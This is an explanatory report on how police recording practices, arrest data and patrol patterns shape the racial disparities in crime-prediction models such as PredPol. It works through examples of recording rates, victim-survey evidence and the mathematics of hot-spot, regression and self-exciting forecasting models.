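# Racial disparity in crime-prediction models: how arrest data and enforcement patterns shape predicted crime counts

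## What crime-prediction models do and where they are used

Crime-prediction models are statistical programs that use police records to estimate how much crime a place will have, or which people will commit or suffer it. Police departments in the United States began using them around 2009, under the name predictive policing, to decide where to send patrols and, in some programmes, whom to visit at home. Much of the argument over these models concerns race. Forecasts built on police records can lead departments to send more officers into Black, Latino and poor neighbourhoods, and those records already depend in part on where officers went before.

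Place-based models predict how much crime a small area will have in a given period, while person-based models predict that a named individual will offend or become a victim. Both rest on the observation that crime is concentrated in a small number of places and among a small share of people. A July 2026 review of the field by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, starts from a 2013 guide by the research organisation RAND. The guide lists four kinds of prediction: where and when crimes will occur, who will offend, who will be a victim, and who committed a past crime, which is more detective work than forecasting.

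Person-based forecasting has a more troubled history than place-based forecasting. From 2011 the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an algorithm to flag residents, some of them minors, as likely future offenders, and then repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. The office permanently ended the programme in a 2024 court settlement. Chicago had dropped its own list, which scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot, in 2019. However, the R Street Institute also finds strong evidence for focused deterrence, in which police identify the people at highest risk, warn them directly and offer them services and support. Both approaches start by identifying people thought to be at high risk, but police then treat those people very differently. Police responses to places thought to be at high risk also vary widely.

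### One patrol shift

The following example is invented, but it combines features of tools that police have used. A mid-sized city wants fewer burglaries. Before the evening shift, software divides the map into boxes 500 feet on a side, about 110 per square mile, and estimates how many burglaries each box will have that evening. The estimates are small fractions, so in practice the department uses them to rank the boxes. It can spare cars for twenty boxes, so the top twenty become the evening's hot spots, meaning small areas with a high recorded or predicted crime count that are chosen for extra patrols.

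To produce that ranking, the model learned from past cases, called training data. In this city, these were several years of burglary records, each with a date, a time and an address. The quantity a model learns to predict is called its target variable. Here it is burglaries recorded in police data, which leaves out any burglary that nobody reported.

A covariate is any other measured factor that goes into the model. One early system used the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events. Risk terrain modelling maps the physical surroundings of crime, using features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant properties, so it can flag a place before anyone has recorded a crime there. Researchers also use "covariate" for a factor, such as median income, that they adjust for when testing whether a forecast is fair.

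When an officer starts her shift, one of the twenty boxes appears on her screen. SoundThinking's *Form 10-K* for 2024, the police-technology company's annual filing, describes this step for its product ResourceRouter. The software directs an officer to a location within her beat, where she stays for a short, timed period, often 15 minutes. The company's theory is that her presence deters crime and that the effect "can last for hours", so she parks where people can see the car and walks round the block before leaving.

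An officer patrolling a predicted zone will probably not meet a burglar. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe described a Philadelphia experiment at a workshop, the proceedings of which appear in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). His team randomly assigned small zones to one of four conditions: officers told of the prediction, a marked car, an unmarked car, or policing as usual. Violent crime did not differ between the conditions. Property crime fell 31% in the zones with marked cars, but that was a reduction of only three crimes over three months in three zones. This implies about ten crimes without the cars, or roughly one per zone per month. With so few crimes, seeing none during a fifteen-minute patrol is no evidence that the forecast was wrong or that the patrol worked.

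While she waits, the officer may stop a car, or search a man and find drugs in his pocket. Either would create a police record that would not exist if the software had sent her somewhere else. Whether that record affects the next forecast depends on which data the department gives the model. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, noted at the National Academies workshop that a forecast built on calls for service can differ from one built on arrests or on all reported crimes, because people differ in how readily they call the police and officers choose when to arrest. A drug arrest would not enter the data in the burglary example, but it would if the model were predicting drug arrests.

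### From pin maps to PredPol

Police forecast crime long before they had software to do it. A sergeant who sent extra officers to streets where he expected trouble was making a prediction. Ratcliffe defends the newer tools by arguing that the sergeant's method had its own biases and left nothing to inspect. Hot-spot mapping made the prediction more explicit. An analyst plotted past crimes, found the clusters and sent patrols there, assuming that next month would look like last month. This model is crude but hard to outperform. Ratcliffe cited a Swedish study in which adding the characteristics of places and residents improved predictions, though predictions based on past crimes alone were still good.

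The term predictive policing caught on in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, began working with federal officials on forecasting. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, funded seven police agencies to develop models. The best-known product came from a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, in about 2010. Its makers founded a company, PredPol, in Santa Cruz two years later. They borrowed a model of earthquake aftershocks, reasoning that one burglary temporarily raises the risk of another nearby, either because the same people come back or because the street is easy to burgle. According to Ferguson, the tool used incident calls, calls for service, and the type, time and place of crimes, but not arrests.

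PredPol became the most widely used software of its kind in the country, helped by encouraging early results. Atlanta tried it in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8 and 9 percent in those zones and rose in zones without the software, and the police department then expanded its use citywide. A before-and-after comparison of two zones cannot rule out that crime would have fallen anyway. A 2015 study with a stronger design ran field trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, and reported that the software outperformed human analysts and modestly reduced crime. Several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

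Cities began to abandon PredPol in California, its home state. The inspector general of the Los Angeles police found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime, and the department dropped it in 2020, a year after closing LASER, its person-focused programme. Also in 2020, Santa Cruz, where the company was based, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Police in the smaller city of Rio Rancho, New Mexico, concluded that they learned little from the software that they did not already know. The company renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 SoundThinking, the maker of the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, announced that it was absorbing Geolitica's engineers, patents and customers, and that Geolitica would close at the end of the year.

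### What is in use in late 2026

The R Street Institute judges that standalone predictive policing "has largely receded" while the impulse behind it has moved into larger police software. SoundThinking's documents fit that description, but the company also announced in a press release that ResourceRouter's customer base had more than doubled during 2024 (SoundThinking, 2025). The release quotes police commanders in South Bend and East Chicago, Indiana, who use the product, but gives no customer count, so the doubling could be from a small base. The company still listed ResourceRouter among its products in a February results announcement (SoundThinking, 2026).

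ResourceRouter does not seem to be central to SoundThinking's plans. The company's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) opens with a letter from the chief executive describing four product lines, built on gunshot sensors, number-plate readers, weapons detectors and a search engine for police records. ResourceRouter is not among them. The search engine, CrimeTracer, has gained functions that an older patrol-forecasting product might have advertised. It automatically writes a briefing for each shift, with recent incidents and crime patterns for the officer's area, and it charts crime counts, trends and hot spots.

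A commander who uses a chart of last month's burglaries to place next month's patrols is treating it as a forecast, though strictly it is not one. Any distortion in the records affects the chart just as it would affect a model. Partly because ordinary charts can be used this way, a count of departments that "use predictive policing" would now mean little. Ferguson told the National Academies workshop that many of the early programmes ended or changed, while predictive analytics became a common part of everyday police systems. A department can therefore keep forecasting crime after it cancels its forecasting contract.

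Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, reported for the Associated Press that the US Border Patrol uses a network of cameras that read number plates and an algorithm that flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route. Agents can then tip off local police, who find a traffic offence to justify a stop. In February 2025, at Border Patrol's request, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. A search found no contraband, but the officer arrested the driver over thousands of dollars in cash. The driver's supervisor said the money came from customers in Latino communities who were used to paying in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges.

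The programme uses financial data as well as driving routes. Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, identified Border Patrol units named Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in the Spokane and Laredo sectors, one on each land border. An agent in the Spokane team reviewed a man's financial activity as he drove across Montana. State police then stopped him, citing an obstructed number plate. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, points to further stops based on driving patterns in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin, and thinks the practice is spreading. It may be, but a list of cases that happened to become public cannot show whether it is.

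Nobody outside the agency knows how well the flags work, and the following accounts are anecdotal. One former agent told Tau and Burke that he found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. A Texas deputy who had searched a flagged car and found nothing said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

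Unlike the burglary forecast, the programme produces no count that an outsider could compare with recorded crime, and the reporters could not establish how the algorithm defines an odd route. The suspicious signs they did identify include short trips to the border region. Such a rule mentions no ethnic group, but it will presumably most affect people with family or customers near the border.

PredPol's British trial, in Kent, took place more than a decade ago and is a poor guide to what British police forces use today. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. That description fits forecasts about particular people much better than forecasts that mark boxes on a map.

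### Disparity and bias

Suppose a burglary model's training data contain 60 recorded burglaries for a mostly Black neighbourhood and 30 for a mostly white one of the same size, and the model predicts twice as many burglaries in the first. A recorded count is the number of offences committed multiplied by the recording rate, the share of offences that end up in police data. Very different combinations of offences and recording rates can therefore produce the same 60 and 30.

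| Situation | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Only offending differs | 120 offences, 50% recorded | 60 offences, 50% recorded |
| Only recording differs | 100 offences, 60% recorded | 100 offences, 30% recorded |
| Both differ | 100 offences, 60% recorded | 75 offences, 40% recorded |

The model receives identical counts in all three rows, so it makes the same forecast in each. An analyst can't tell from the counts alone which row the city is in, and needs either evidence from outside the police data or a good argument about how the records were produced.

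The two-to-one gap is a disparity, which means a measured difference between groups. It may or may not also be a bias, a word people use for two separate complaints. One is that a number is wrong about what it is supposed to represent. In the second row, the forecast is badly wrong about burglaries committed, although it may be perfectly accurate about burglaries recorded. The other complaint is injustice, which can apply even when the numbers are right. In the first row, a resident might accept every figure and still object that her neighbourhood is poor because of past discrimination, or that the extra patrols will mostly stop her sons.

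Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop about an algorithm he had worked with that predicted who would become a victim of crime more accurately when it included race. But he noted that race is often a proxy for a history of discrimination and unequal access to resources. The designers left race off by default, and Ratcliffe knew of nobody who had switched it on.

A higher forecast may also benefit a neighborhood. Over 90% of shooting victims in Philadelphia were non-white, and Ratcliffe argues that prediction could bring protection to communities that police have historically served badly. But residents may see the extra patrols that follow a higher forecast as surveillance.

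When a model predicts more crime in Black or poor neighbourhoods, it matters how much of the gap comes from differences in offending and how much from differences in how crime is recorded. Researchers could in principle estimate each share from evidence, but deciding which part is unfair takes more than evidence. So far, much of that decision has been made by the people who chose the model's target variable and the people who chose what patrols would do on arrival.

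## How offences become police records

Before a burglary can enter a forecasting model's training data, the householder has to call the police or an officer has to notice the break-in. An officer then has to write a report, and the department has to file it as a burglary. If the model is trained on arrests, the police must also arrest someone. An offence can drop out of the data at any of these steps, and the chance that it does depends on the type of crime, who was involved and where it happened.

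### From offence to file

Police learn of an offence when a victim or witness reports it (a reported incident) or when an officer finds it (a discovered incident). Most recorded burglaries are reported, because officers are rarely nearby when they happen. Almost all recorded drug possession offences are discovered, because neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to call the police. Extra patrols can therefore change the number of recorded drug offences much more easily than the number of recorded burglaries.

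An officer who answers a call may write a report, settle the matter informally or conclude that no crime took place. The department then classifies any report. The Los Angeles police take about 180,000 crime reports a year and sort them into 226 types, according to *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Some types are hard to tell apart. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics counts a break-in as burglary if the intruder stole or tried to steal something, and as trespassing if not. When a door has been forced but nothing is missing, the officer has to guess whether the intruder tried to steal something.

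Few police contacts end in arrest. The Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public in an average year, and Brantingham and colleagues put the share that end in arrest at 1.6%. Officers can instead warn people, tell them to move on or detain them briefly. An arrest record therefore reflects an officer's choice as well as a possible offence.

National figures omit slightly more offences than local police records do, because some departments don't send their counts to the FBI. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) uses data from agencies serving 96% of the population. The missing data matter to researchers who compare cities, but not to a department forecasting from its own records.

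### One count, two unknowns

The recording-rate identity from the previous section, recorded count = offences × recording rate, also applies to comparisons. For two areas, A and B, dividing one count by the other gives:

recorded A ÷ recorded B = (offences A ÷ offences B) × (recording rate A ÷ recording rate B)

The police know only the left-hand side, so they cannot work out the two ratios on the right separately. More years of the same records do not help, because each year adds one more count and two more unknowns.

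Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 offences a year, and residents of both report 40% of them. Police then record 400 reported offences in each district, and 600 go unreported. South has more patrols, so police there discover 20% of the unreported offences, or 120, while police in North discover 5%, or 30. The records therefore contain 430 offences in North and 520 in South, about 1.2 times as many, even though the same number occurred in each district.

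Suppose the discovery rates are the same for an offence that nobody reports, such as drug possession. Of 1,000 offences in each district, police find 50 in North and 200 in South, a ratio of 4. The difference in policing is the same as before, but the ratio is higher because the counts no longer include residents' reports.

If *p* is the share of offences that residents report and *d* is the share of the remainder that police discover, the recording rate is *p* + (1 − *p*)*d*. As *p* rises towards 1, the discovery term shrinks and patrols have less effect on the rate. This assumes that the police write up and correctly classify every offence they learn of. If they don't, the rate has to be multiplied by the share of those offences that they do write up and classify correctly.

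Differences in reporting can also offset differences in patrolling. If South's residents distrusted the police and reported only 29% of offences, the records would contain 290 reported offences and 142 discovered by police, or 432 in all, almost the same as North's 430. An analyst comparing only these totals could not tell that South's police discover four times as large a share of unreported crime, or that South's victims report offences much less often.

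### What victims report

Most of what researchers know about crime reporting in the United States comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey. In a normal year, interviewers ask about 240,000 people whether they have been victims of crime and whether the police found out. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives the latest published reporting rates. The table below combines four of those rates with the invented discovery rates for North and South, again assuming 1,000 offences in each district.

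| Offence | Share reported, 2024 | Records in North | Records in South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 75% | 763 | 800 | 1.05 |
| Robbery | 73% | 747 | 787 | 1.05 |
| Burglary | 41% | 437 | 526 | 1.20 |
| Other household theft | 25% | 291 | 403 | 1.38 |
| Drug possession | 0% (assumed) | 50 | 200 | 4.00 |

The ratios for burglary and theft are probably too high. Police rarely find a fifth of the burglaries that nobody reports, and the survey's "reported" category already includes cases where officers were at the scene. But the order of the rows should hold in any city where patrols differ between districts. Patrols can easily distort drug counts but not car theft counts, perhaps because car owners usually want an insurance payment and so report the theft.

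The robbery figure is uncertain. An estimated 42% of robberies were reported to police in 2023 and 73% in 2024, and at the 2023 rate the ratio in the table would be 1.19. The Bureau was testing a new questionnaire in 2024 and gave the old one to only half the usual sample. Asher, in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, thinks the smaller sample is the most likely reason for that year's jump in the reporting of serious violence. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, adds that only about 49% of the people selected answered the survey, and that the published margins of error do not account for any differences between people who answered and people who did not.

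The new questionnaire may also lower the reporting rates. The old version produced an estimate of 561,000 rapes and sexual assaults for 2024, and the new one produced 911,000 (Truman and Tapp, 2026, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*). The two versions gave nearly the same estimate for robbery. The gap was generally larger for crimes that often go unreported (Asher, 2026, *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*). If victims did not report most of the extra offences to the police, the true reporting rates for those crimes are lower than the published ones. The Bureau has not yet released reporting rates for 2025.

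The share of crimes reported to police varies by place as well as by offence. *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023* (Wang and Thompson, 2025) pools four years of interviews, which makes its estimates steadier. City residents reported 25% of property crimes and 38% of violent crimes, while rural residents reported 36% and 51%. Burglary was an exception, with similar rates in cities (42%) and rural areas (44%).

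These reporting rates make the gap between urban and rural crime smaller in police records than it really is. In 2024 urban households suffered 182 property crimes per 1,000 and rural households 48, a ratio of 3.8. Multiplying by the reporting rates gives about 46 and 17 crimes per 1,000 reported to police, a ratio of 2.6. The calculation is rough because the years do not match exactly. Still, it is evidence that police data do not always exaggerate crime in the places that have the most of it.

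National figures do not show that Black victims are less likely to report violent crime, despite the history of relations between Black Americans and the police. In 2024 Black victims reported 51% of violent crimes, and white and Hispanic victims each reported 48%. In 2023 the figures were 56% for Black victims and 42% for white victims. But national averages can hide large differences between neighbourhoods. Reporting rates vary between the districts of Bogotá, for example, according to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026). American researchers usually have no survey large enough to measure reporting rates in a single city.

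### Serious violence

The North and South example holds offending equal to isolate the effect of recording. For serious violence, actual offending usually isn't equal, and several kinds of evidence that do not depend on where police patrol show this.

Homicide is the clearest case because police learn of nearly every killing, whether or not they were patrolling nearby. The recording rate is therefore close to 100% everywhere, and a recorded ratio is close to the real one. Patrol patterns are thus very unlikely to explain the concentration of shootings among Philadelphia's non-white residents that Ratcliffe described.

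Researchers can measure nonfatal violence by asking victims about it. Tapp and Coen estimate that people in households with incomes under $25,000 suffered 23 serious violent crimes (rape, sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault) per 1,000 people in 2024, compared with 8 in households with incomes of $200,000 or more. The gap between Black and white people was smaller, at 11 and 9 per 1,000, and may partly be noise because that year's sample was reduced. The rate for city residents was about twice the rural rate.

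Victims also report the offender's perceived race. In 2024 they perceived the offender as Black in 28% of violent incidents and as white in 47%, while Black people made up 12% of the population and white people 60%. The offender shares leave out the 19% of incidents in which the offender's race was unknown, and victims can be wrong about race, particularly when a stranger attacks them in the dark. Such errors would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

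The Sentencing Project's *One in Five* similarly concludes that higher arrest rates among people of colour correspond to higher offending for certain violent crimes and, to a lesser extent, for property crimes. It bases this on a comparison of arrests with victim surveys and people's reports of their own offending. In 2019, Black Americans accounted for 36% of arrests for serious violent crimes and 51% of arrests for murder. The Sentencing Project campaigns for less imprisonment, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the difference in offending.

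Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. This is close to true for burglary, since the victim is usually out and most burglars are never caught. But victims of robbery and assault are present during the crime, and victim surveys ask them about the offender whether or not anyone called the police, so the claim goes too far for those offences.

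None of this gives a city a recording rate for each neighbourhood. The victim survey is designed for national estimates, and a single district might contain few respondents or none. A local analyst can still use homicide as a rough check. If South has five times as many killings as North and five times as many recorded robberies, unequal recording is unlikely to explain much of the robbery gap. The check works less well for smaller areas, where a year may pass without a killing, and it is of little use for theft or drug offences.

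### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Some models, particularly those that score individuals, learn from arrests. Their designers hope that arrests track offending closely enough to stand in for it. However, if police are more likely to arrest a Black offender than a white one for the same offence, these models will overstate the risk that Black people pose.

*Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) tested this for violent crime. The researchers chose violent crime because the victim usually sees the offender, so police have a record of the offender's race even when they arrest nobody. Those records contain only the offences that police learned of, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing.

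The researchers used 11,145 incidents from the victim survey to estimate how likely the police were to hear of an offence, given characteristics such as the injury, the weapon, the relationship between the people involved and the time of day. They then took police files for 2006 to 2015 and weighted each offence by one divided by that likelihood. An assault with a 50% chance of reaching the police counts as two assaults, one known to them and one unknown, and an assault with a 25% chance counts as four. The sum of the weights is an estimate of all offences committed, which can serve as the denominator for an arrest rate.

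About half of violent offences reached the police, and about one in five ended in arrest. The table shows arrest rates for single-offender incidents.

| Offence | Arrests per known offence: white / Black offender | Arrests per offence committed: white / Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 33% / 17% | 17% / 9% |
| Aggravated assault | 56% / 40% | 34% / 25% |
| Simple assault | 50% / 38% | 22% / 18% |
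| Sex offences | 24% / 22% | 5% / 5% |

For robbery and assault, white offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested. Among the Black and white offenders in the study, white people committed an estimated 61% of the offences and made up 59% of the offenders on file. The arrest rates imply that they made up about 66% of those arrested. A model trained on arrests in this sample would therefore slightly understate Black offenders' share of violent crime.

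Much of the difference disappeared when Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime. Race then made almost no difference to the likelihood of arrest for either type of assault or for sex offences, but the odds of arrest for robbery were still about 23% higher for white offenders. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), an earlier paper by Fogliato and others, also found higher arrest rates for white offenders in robbery and assault, and traced much of the gap to differences between jurisdictions. Police solve a larger share of crimes in some places than in others, and the racial mix of offenders also varies from place to place.

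The adjusted averages obscure at least one pattern. The offender's race hardly affected the likelihood of arrest in assaults on white victims, but when the victim was Black, white offenders were considerably more likely to be arrested than Black offenders. This may be because police put less effort into responding to violence within Black communities, or because witnesses there are less willing to help police. Either would lower the arrest rate for Black offenders and leave Black victims less protected.

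There are reasons for caution about these estimates. The researchers assumed that police record every crime they learn of, so they left out the officer's decision at the doorstep, described earlier, about whether to record a crime. The agencies in their data were disproportionately southern, and the researchers found that their arrest model did not fit the data properly. Other evidence is consistent with the estimates, however. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation (CJLF), an advocacy group that rejects most claims of racial bias in arrests, summarised a federal study that compared the race of arrested people with victims' descriptions of offenders. With one exception, each group's share of arrests for nonfatal violence matched its share of offenders in crimes reported to police, within the survey's margin of error.

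For violent crime, then, arrests are a tolerable guide to the racial make-up of offenders but a poor guide to how much violence there is, since four in five offences lead to no arrest. The finding does not apply to offences that officers discover themselves, where the officer alone decides whether to create a record.

### Drug crime and the people police stop

Researchers cannot survey victims about drug use, so they ask people about their own use. Using a national health survey, Lum and Isaac estimated in *To predict and serve?* (2016) that drug use in Oakland, California, was roughly equal across racial groups. Drug arrests, however, were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas. Comparing surveys of use with arrests is imperfect because some respondents lie, and a drug arrest may be for selling rather than using, or may follow a complaint about an open-air market. But the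 survey is the better measure of drug use, because people have much more reason to hide drugs from the police than from a health researcher.

Many drug arrests begin with a stop. An officer sees hundreds of people on a shift and stops a few of them, and only those few enter the records. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) explains how this selection can distort research on the use of force. Much of that research compares how often police use force against the Black and white people they have stopped. If police stop Black people on weaker grounds, the comparison is skewed and can make biased policing look fair.

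In a hypothetical example, officers pass 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people. In each group, 100 people are behaving in a seriously suspicious way, and officers stop all of them. For trivial reasons, they also stop 100 of the other Black people but none of the other white people. Officers use force in 20% of the serious stops of white people, 25% of the serious stops of Black people and 5% of the trivial stops.

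The records then contain 100 stops of white people, with force used in 20 (20%), and 200 stops of Black people, with force used in 30 (15%). Officers in the example discriminated against Black people twice, first in choosing whom to stop and then in deciding when to use force, but the trivial stops lowered the rate of force for Black people. An analyst who looked only at these rates might conclude that police treat Black people more gently. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo reanalysed published research on New York's stop records and found that the usual method could severely understate bias or miss it altogether.

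Gaebler and colleagues replied in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2022) that the records are more useful than this suggests. In the example, an analyst who knew which stops were serious could compare only those and would find the correct rates, 20% and 25%. More generally, the analyst must be able to adjust for every relevant difference between the two groups within the records. Gaebler and colleagues think some datasets come close to meeting this condition, and their example is prosecutors' decisions about whom to charge after arrest. Prosecutors work largely from a written file, and a researcher may be able to see much of it. A police officer on the street reacts to gestures, tone and much else that is never recorded. The reply therefore seems stronger for prosecutors' decisions than for street stops.

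Zhao, Keele, Small and Joffe proposed another correction in *A Note on Post-Treatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing* (2022). They multiply the ratio found in the records by an outside estimate of how much more often police stop one group than the other. In the example, the ratio in the records is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75, and police stop Black people twice as often. Multiplying 0.75 by 2 gives 1.5, the correct ratio for everyone the officers passed (30 uses of force against 20). The method has the same structure as the recording-rate identity and also needs a number that police records do not contain. When applied to New York, it indicated that the uncorrected comparison may severely understate the disparity.

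Even where Gaebler and colleagues are right, their method measures what happened after the stop. A crime model trained on drugs found in stops leaves out the people whom officers chose not to stop. If ten people in each of two streets are carrying drugs and officers search people in only one, the model will predict more drug crime in the street they searched.

### Records from unlawful policing

Officers may also record offences dishonestly, a possibility the examples so far have left out. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) uses "dirty data" to mean records shaped by corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing, including planted evidence, false arrests and crime figures that a department manipulated to look better. The paper examines thirteen American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive tools while under official investigation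 or court-supervised reform for such practices.

The strength of the study's evidence varied between jurisdictions. It found a direct link in Chicago, where records from the period of unlawful policing went into the system that scored individuals. In New Orleans, it rated the risk as extremely high. Maricopa County, Arizona, had ample evidence of unlawful policing, but too little public information about the software to properly assess what data had gone into it. The study shows that a department can have both problems at once, and that in Chicago one fed the other. It did not measure how much any forecast changed as a result.

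The damage from false records should depend on the type of record. A false arrest records an offence that never happened, so the recording-rate identity needs an extra term for invented offences, which victim surveys would not reveal. Invented offences matter most for models trained on arrests or stops, as Chicago's was. Brantingham and colleagues point out that most place-based models use crimes reported by the public. Officers have fewer chances to invent those, though they can still misfile them.

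Brantingham tested how misfiling affects a crime-prediction model, in separate work that Semsar and colleagues summarise. An officer might downgrade an offence, so that it drops out of the category the model predicts, or upgrade a lesser one into it. Brantingham simulated downgrading by removing 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the crimes from a real dataset, and upgrading by adding crimes in the same proportions. He refitted the model and checked whether its parameters, the numbers it estimates from the data, had moved more than one standard deviation from their original values. Only substantial downgrading moved them that far, but upgrading had a noticeable effect at 10%.

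That is mildly encouraging for a department with a few careless or prejudiced officers. But a parameter change of less than one standard deviation could still move a street into or out of the evening's top twenty. The effect of misfiling also depends on where it happens. If officers in both North and South downgrade a tenth of the offences on file, both counts fall by a tenth and the ratio stays at 1.2. If only North's officers do it, North's count falls from 430 to 387 while South's stays at 520, and the ratio rises to 1.34.

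## How forecasting models turn records into predicted counts

Three types of model are common in place-based forecasting. Kernel density estimation smooths past crimes into a map, count regression relates crime to the features of a place, and self-exciting models assume that each crime temporarily raises the risk of another. None requires race as an input. But analysts fit all three to recorded crime, so each estimates the number of offences multiplied by the share that is recorded.

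### Kernel density estimation

Many hot-spot maps rely on this method. The software places a small, smooth hill on the map at each recorded crime, highest at the crime itself and fading with distance, and then adds up the hills. With bell-shaped hills, the estimated number of crimes per unit of area at a point *s* is:

density(s) = Σ [1 ÷ (2πh²)] × exp(−dᵢ² ÷ 2h²)

In this formula, dᵢ is the distance from *s* to recorded crime *i*, and Σ means adding up the results for every recorded crime in the chosen period. The analyst sets the bandwidth, *h*, which controls how widely each hill spreads. The term in square brackets gives each hill a volume of one, so the map adds up to the number of recorded crimes.

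For example, a forecast might use a box 150 metres on a side and a bandwidth of 150 metres. If police recorded one burglary last year at the centre of the box, one 150 metres from the centre and one 300 metres away, the exponential terms are 1, 0.61 and 0.14, which add up to 1.74. Dividing by 2πh² and multiplying by the area of the box gives about 0.28 burglaries a year. This is less than the one burglary recorded in the box because the method spreads most of each burglary over the surrounding area.

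If the victim at the centre had never called the police, the estimate would have been 0.12. Unrecorded crimes also lower the estimates for whole areas. If police record 43% of burglaries in one part of the city and 52% in another, the hills will on average add up to 43% and 52% of what complete records would have produced. If the recording rate were the same everywhere, every estimate would be too low but the order of the boxes would on average stay the same, whereas rates that differ between places can change the order.

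### Count regression

Regression brings in covariates. The simplest version for counts, Poisson regression, assumes that the count in each area follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for the number of independent events in a fixed period. The mean for area *i*, λᵢ, depends on the area's covariates:

log λᵢ = β₀ + β₁x₁ᵢ + β₂x₂ᵢ + …

Each *x* is a covariate, such as the number of bars, and each β is a coefficient, which the software sets to make the recorded counts as probable as possible. Suppose that for monthly burglaries the coefficients are 0.5 for β₀, 0.2 for each bar and 0.03 for each vacant house. For an area with two bars and ten vacant houses, the sum is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the forecast is exp(1.2), or about 3.3 burglaries a month. Because the formula uses a logarithm, effects multiply, so a third bar would raise the forecast by 22%, to 4.1.

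A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but crime counts usually vary more than that. Negative binomial regression allows for this by setting the variance to λ + αλ². With α at 0.5, the variance in the example rises from 3.3 to 8.8. The larger variance widens the margin of error but usually changes the forecast itself very little. The method accounts for random scatter, so it does not correct the consistent shortfall caused by missing records.

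Missing records are also unusually hard to detect in Poisson counts. If offences follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and police record each one independently with probability *r*, the records follow a Poisson distribution with mean *r*λ. Complete records from a place with fewer offences could have the same distribution, so testing how well the model fits the records cannot show that some are missing.

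Differences in recording can also distort the coefficients. North and South, the two invented districts from the previous section, have 430 and 520 recorded offences, although 1,000 were committed in each. Suppose South has ten more vacant houses than North, vacant houses have no effect on crime, and an analyst uses them as the only covariate. The coefficient will be log(520 ÷ 430) ÷ 10, or 0.019, so each vacant house will appear to add about 2% to crime, even though South's heavier patrols explain the whole difference in recorded offences. The model will overpredict crime in any other district with many vacant houses, even one that police patrol as lightly as North. If Black residents are more likely to live near vacant houses, the forecasts will also differ by race.

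Some covariates are themselves police records. In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested logistic regression, a related method that predicts whether any crime will occur instead of how many. Its inputs for each 400-foot box included earlier crime counts, juvenile arrests in the past six months and the presence of residents on probation or parole (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*).

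### PredPol's self-exciting model

PredPol's founders published their formula in the report of their Los Angeles and Kent trials, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. For a single box it is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ(t) | Predicted rate of recorded crime in the box at time *t*, in crimes per day |
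| μ | The box's background rate, estimated from the past year's records |
| tᵢ | The time of each earlier recorded crime in the box |
| θ | The average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers |
| ω | How fast the effect fades; the average delay before a triggered crime is 1 ÷ ω days |

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Police recorded one burglary there two days ago and another ten days ago. The recent one adds 0.02 × exp(−0.2), or about 0.016, and the older one adds 0.02 × exp(−1), or about 0.007. The forecast is about 0.034 burglaries a day, which is more than three times the background rate but still only about one a month. If nobody had reported the burglary two days ago, the forecast would be about 0.017, and the box might not be on that evening's list.

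Nobody can see whether one burglary triggered another, so the software estimates μ, θ and ω from the timing of the records. It starts with guessed values and repeats two steps until the values barely change. The first step divides each crime between its possible causes. If a new burglary happened in the example box today, the software would treat it as 30% background, 49% an aftershock of the recent burglary and 22% an aftershock of the older one (rounded). The second step uses these shares to calculate new values. The background rate becomes the box's total of background shares divided by the number of days, θ becomes the total of aftershock shares divided by the number of crimes, and ω becomes one divided by the average delay.

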